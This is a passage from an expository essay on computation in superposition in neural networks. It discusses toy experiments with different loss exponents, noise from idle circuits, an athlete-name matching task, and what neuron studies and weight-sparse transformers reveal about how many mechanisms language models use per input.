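Squared error barely distinguishes the two options, but the fourth power strongly favours the second. The network trained with squared error computed only half the functions, while the one trained with the fourth power computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 100% of the mean with squared error and 3% with the fourth power. Every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave a solution similar to the fourth power's.

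In this network, each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves about a dozen functions. A feature has a weight of about 0.34 on its own neurons and −0.02 on the others. When the researchers moved the activations caused by one feature onto the neurons of a second feature, the second feature's output was always the largest. The outputs are consistently slightly too small, because scaling them down reduces interference with inactive functions.

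This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition and that each function can end up on a small share of the neurons. But each circuit is a single ReLU, and the network has only one computing layer. The result does not show whether the same happens with several layers, or whether anything like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear.

### Noise that a single layer doesn't have

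A one-layer network with clean inputs has no noise from idle circuits, because a feature that is off has a value of exactly zero. In a deeper network, the same feature would have a small false value, which would add noise to every neuron that reads it.

Suppose each idle feature carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about what the formula predicts for an idle circuit's on/off variable in the rotation network when three circuits are in use. A neuron that reads 100 such features with a weight of 1 each receives noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a neuron that reads five, the standard deviation is 0.22. If both neurons have a bias of −0.5, noise alone switches the first on about 31% of the time and the second about 1% of the time.

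Averaging over many neurons reduces noise but doesn't remove it, whereas a neuron whose input stays below zero passes no noise on. This may explain why Newgas found dense wiring with noise-free inputs, while Linsefors found that adding noise during training made each circuit connect to few neurons. But Linsefors trained her networks on squared error, which doesn't favour keeping circuits distinct.

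Noise is one possible cause of sparse wiring, but the fourth-power network connected each function to only a few neurons without any added noise. It also had half as many neurons as functions, while Newgas's standard network had ten times as many neurons as features. The fourth-power network's loss and shortage of neurons may therefore be other causes. A clearer test would train networks with at least two computing layers on a loss that rewards keeping the circuits distinct.

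### Tasks that don't need superposition

Training may also produce one mechanism that does many things, in which case superposition isn't needed. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about two hand-built networks, gives an example with the names of eight famous athletes. The network receives a first name and a last name, and has to classify whether they belong to the same athlete.

The hand-built solution with superposition has six neurons. Each neuron responds when both names come from its own set of four athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. If three neurons fire, the names match. With "Peyton Ruth", which combines Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, only two fire.

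In a six-neuron network trained on the task, only a couple of neurons worked like this. Others formed pairs that used a different method. For example, "Babe" might have the score 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has 2 and "Manning" −2. The scores of a first and last name then add up to zero only when both belong to the same athlete. Two neurons, one for positive totals and one for negative, are enough to detect a mismatch. They could handle any number of athletes, provided that no name belongs to two of them.

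If we count each athlete as a mechanism, the first solution stores eight mechanisms and uses one of them on a matching pair. The second uses a single mechanism on every input. The number of facts a network has learned is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms it stores. The second solution doesn't identify which athlete the names refer to, so a network that needed to recall the athlete's sport might still require separate mechanisms.

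*Rotations in Superposition* similarly suggests that a language model could store the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris as part of a single mechanism for texts that continue with "Paris". The post also includes Bushnaq's very early results from decomposing GPT-2 Small and similar models, in which a layer rarely had more rank-one pieces than neurons. He expects much wider models to have more pieces relative to their neurons, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical maximum.

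If a layer has no more mechanisms than neurons, each mechanism of width 1 could have its own neuron, and interference would not limit $z$. The layer might still use few mechanisms per input because most of what it has learned is irrelevant to any one text. A small $z$ in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model computes in superposition.

### Neurons and weights in language models

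Parameter decomposition suggests that a small language model uses about 2.1% of its live components at each position, but the decomposition's training procedure rewards low counts. Evidence from methods that don't search for a sparse set of weight components would be useful.

The finding by Arora and colleagues that about 100 neurons can control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs is closer to this, because it is about the model's own neurons. We wouldn't expect so few neurons to be enough if all language model circuits were like Newgas's AND gates. He estimates that the noise variance in a gate is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so keeping 100 of the 1,000 would make it ten times as large. The finding therefore gives some support to the prediction that circuits are concentrated in few neurons.

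The finding is much weaker evidence about $z$, because a hundred neurons could belong to a hundred mechanisms or to one. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons per layer, a single circuit of width 10 with seven copies of each neuron occupies 70 neurons in every layer. The finding also concerns one behaviour at a time. When a model produces a verb, it also has to track the topic, tense and style of the text. If it needed 50 such behaviours at once and each used a different 100 neurons, 5,000 neurons would be involved, even though each separate study would find a small circuit.

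A neuron-based search could still produce evidence against the theory. If most behaviours needed a large share of a layer's neurons, and removing any part of that share did damage, it would be hard to see how noise could stay under control in the way Linsefors describes. But we would expect to find a small circuit for one behaviour whether the network had few mechanisms in use or many.

Weight-sparse transformers, language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, are even less informative about $z$, because the restriction limits how many nonzero weights the whole network has rather than how many it uses on each input. Such a network could use all its remaining weights on every input, while a network with no zero weights could use only five of its 20,000 circuits on any one input.

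Such a restriction can even remove the need for superposition. A layer with 10,000 neurons and a full weight matrix has 100 million weights, which by the earlier parameter count is enough for at most a million circuits of width 10. If only one weight in a thousand is non-zero, 100,000 weights remain, and the limit drops to about 1,000 circuits. (This ignores the information in the choice of which weights to keep.) The layer can also fit 1,000 circuits on separate neurons, so they could all run at once without interference.

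Weight-sparse models may be easier to understand for this reason, but they are trained under an unusual restriction, so we can't infer from their circuits how many mechanisms an ordinary model uses. Searching for a small circuit inside them also raises the faithfulness problem from the previous section.

### Sparse data and the loss that rewards it

In the toy experiments, the researchers decide how sparse the data are. Newgas switched on exactly three features out of 100, and the fourth-power network had two active on average. Real text isn't labeled with the mechanisms it requires, and some passages may need far more than others.

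A network can use few circuits on average and still make large errors on some inputs. Suppose 99% of inputs use five circuits and 1% use 500. The mean is about ten, which is tolerable in the example with 20,000 circuits, but on the rare inputs the typical error is more than three times the signal. A network could partly avoid this by giving separate neurons to circuits that often run together, just as the hand-built design separates the neurons of a single circuit. Whether that is possible depends on which mechanisms the network uses together on real text, and neither the toy models nor the studies of single behaviours measure this.

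It is also unclear whether training leads language models to compute in superposition, because changing the exponent in the loss function determined whether the toy network did. Language models train on the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. When the model's score for that token is far too low, this loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in the score, less steeply than a squared error. However, a commenter on the post by Bhagat and colleagues suggested that discrete answers could also favour superposition, as could computations whose later steps depend on many imprecise earlier results. Language models have both, so the toy results don't settle which solution their training would produce.

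Results from the trained networks also can't distinguish a limit on active features from a limit on mechanisms in use. In the network with 100 functions, each feature has exactly one function, so the two counts are always equal. In the AND task, three active features use three gates and ten use 45, so denser features always mean more gates in use. To tell the limits apart, researchers would have to train a network on features that are usually active but whose mechanisms are rarely needed, as with the 10,000 gates that share one dense feature.
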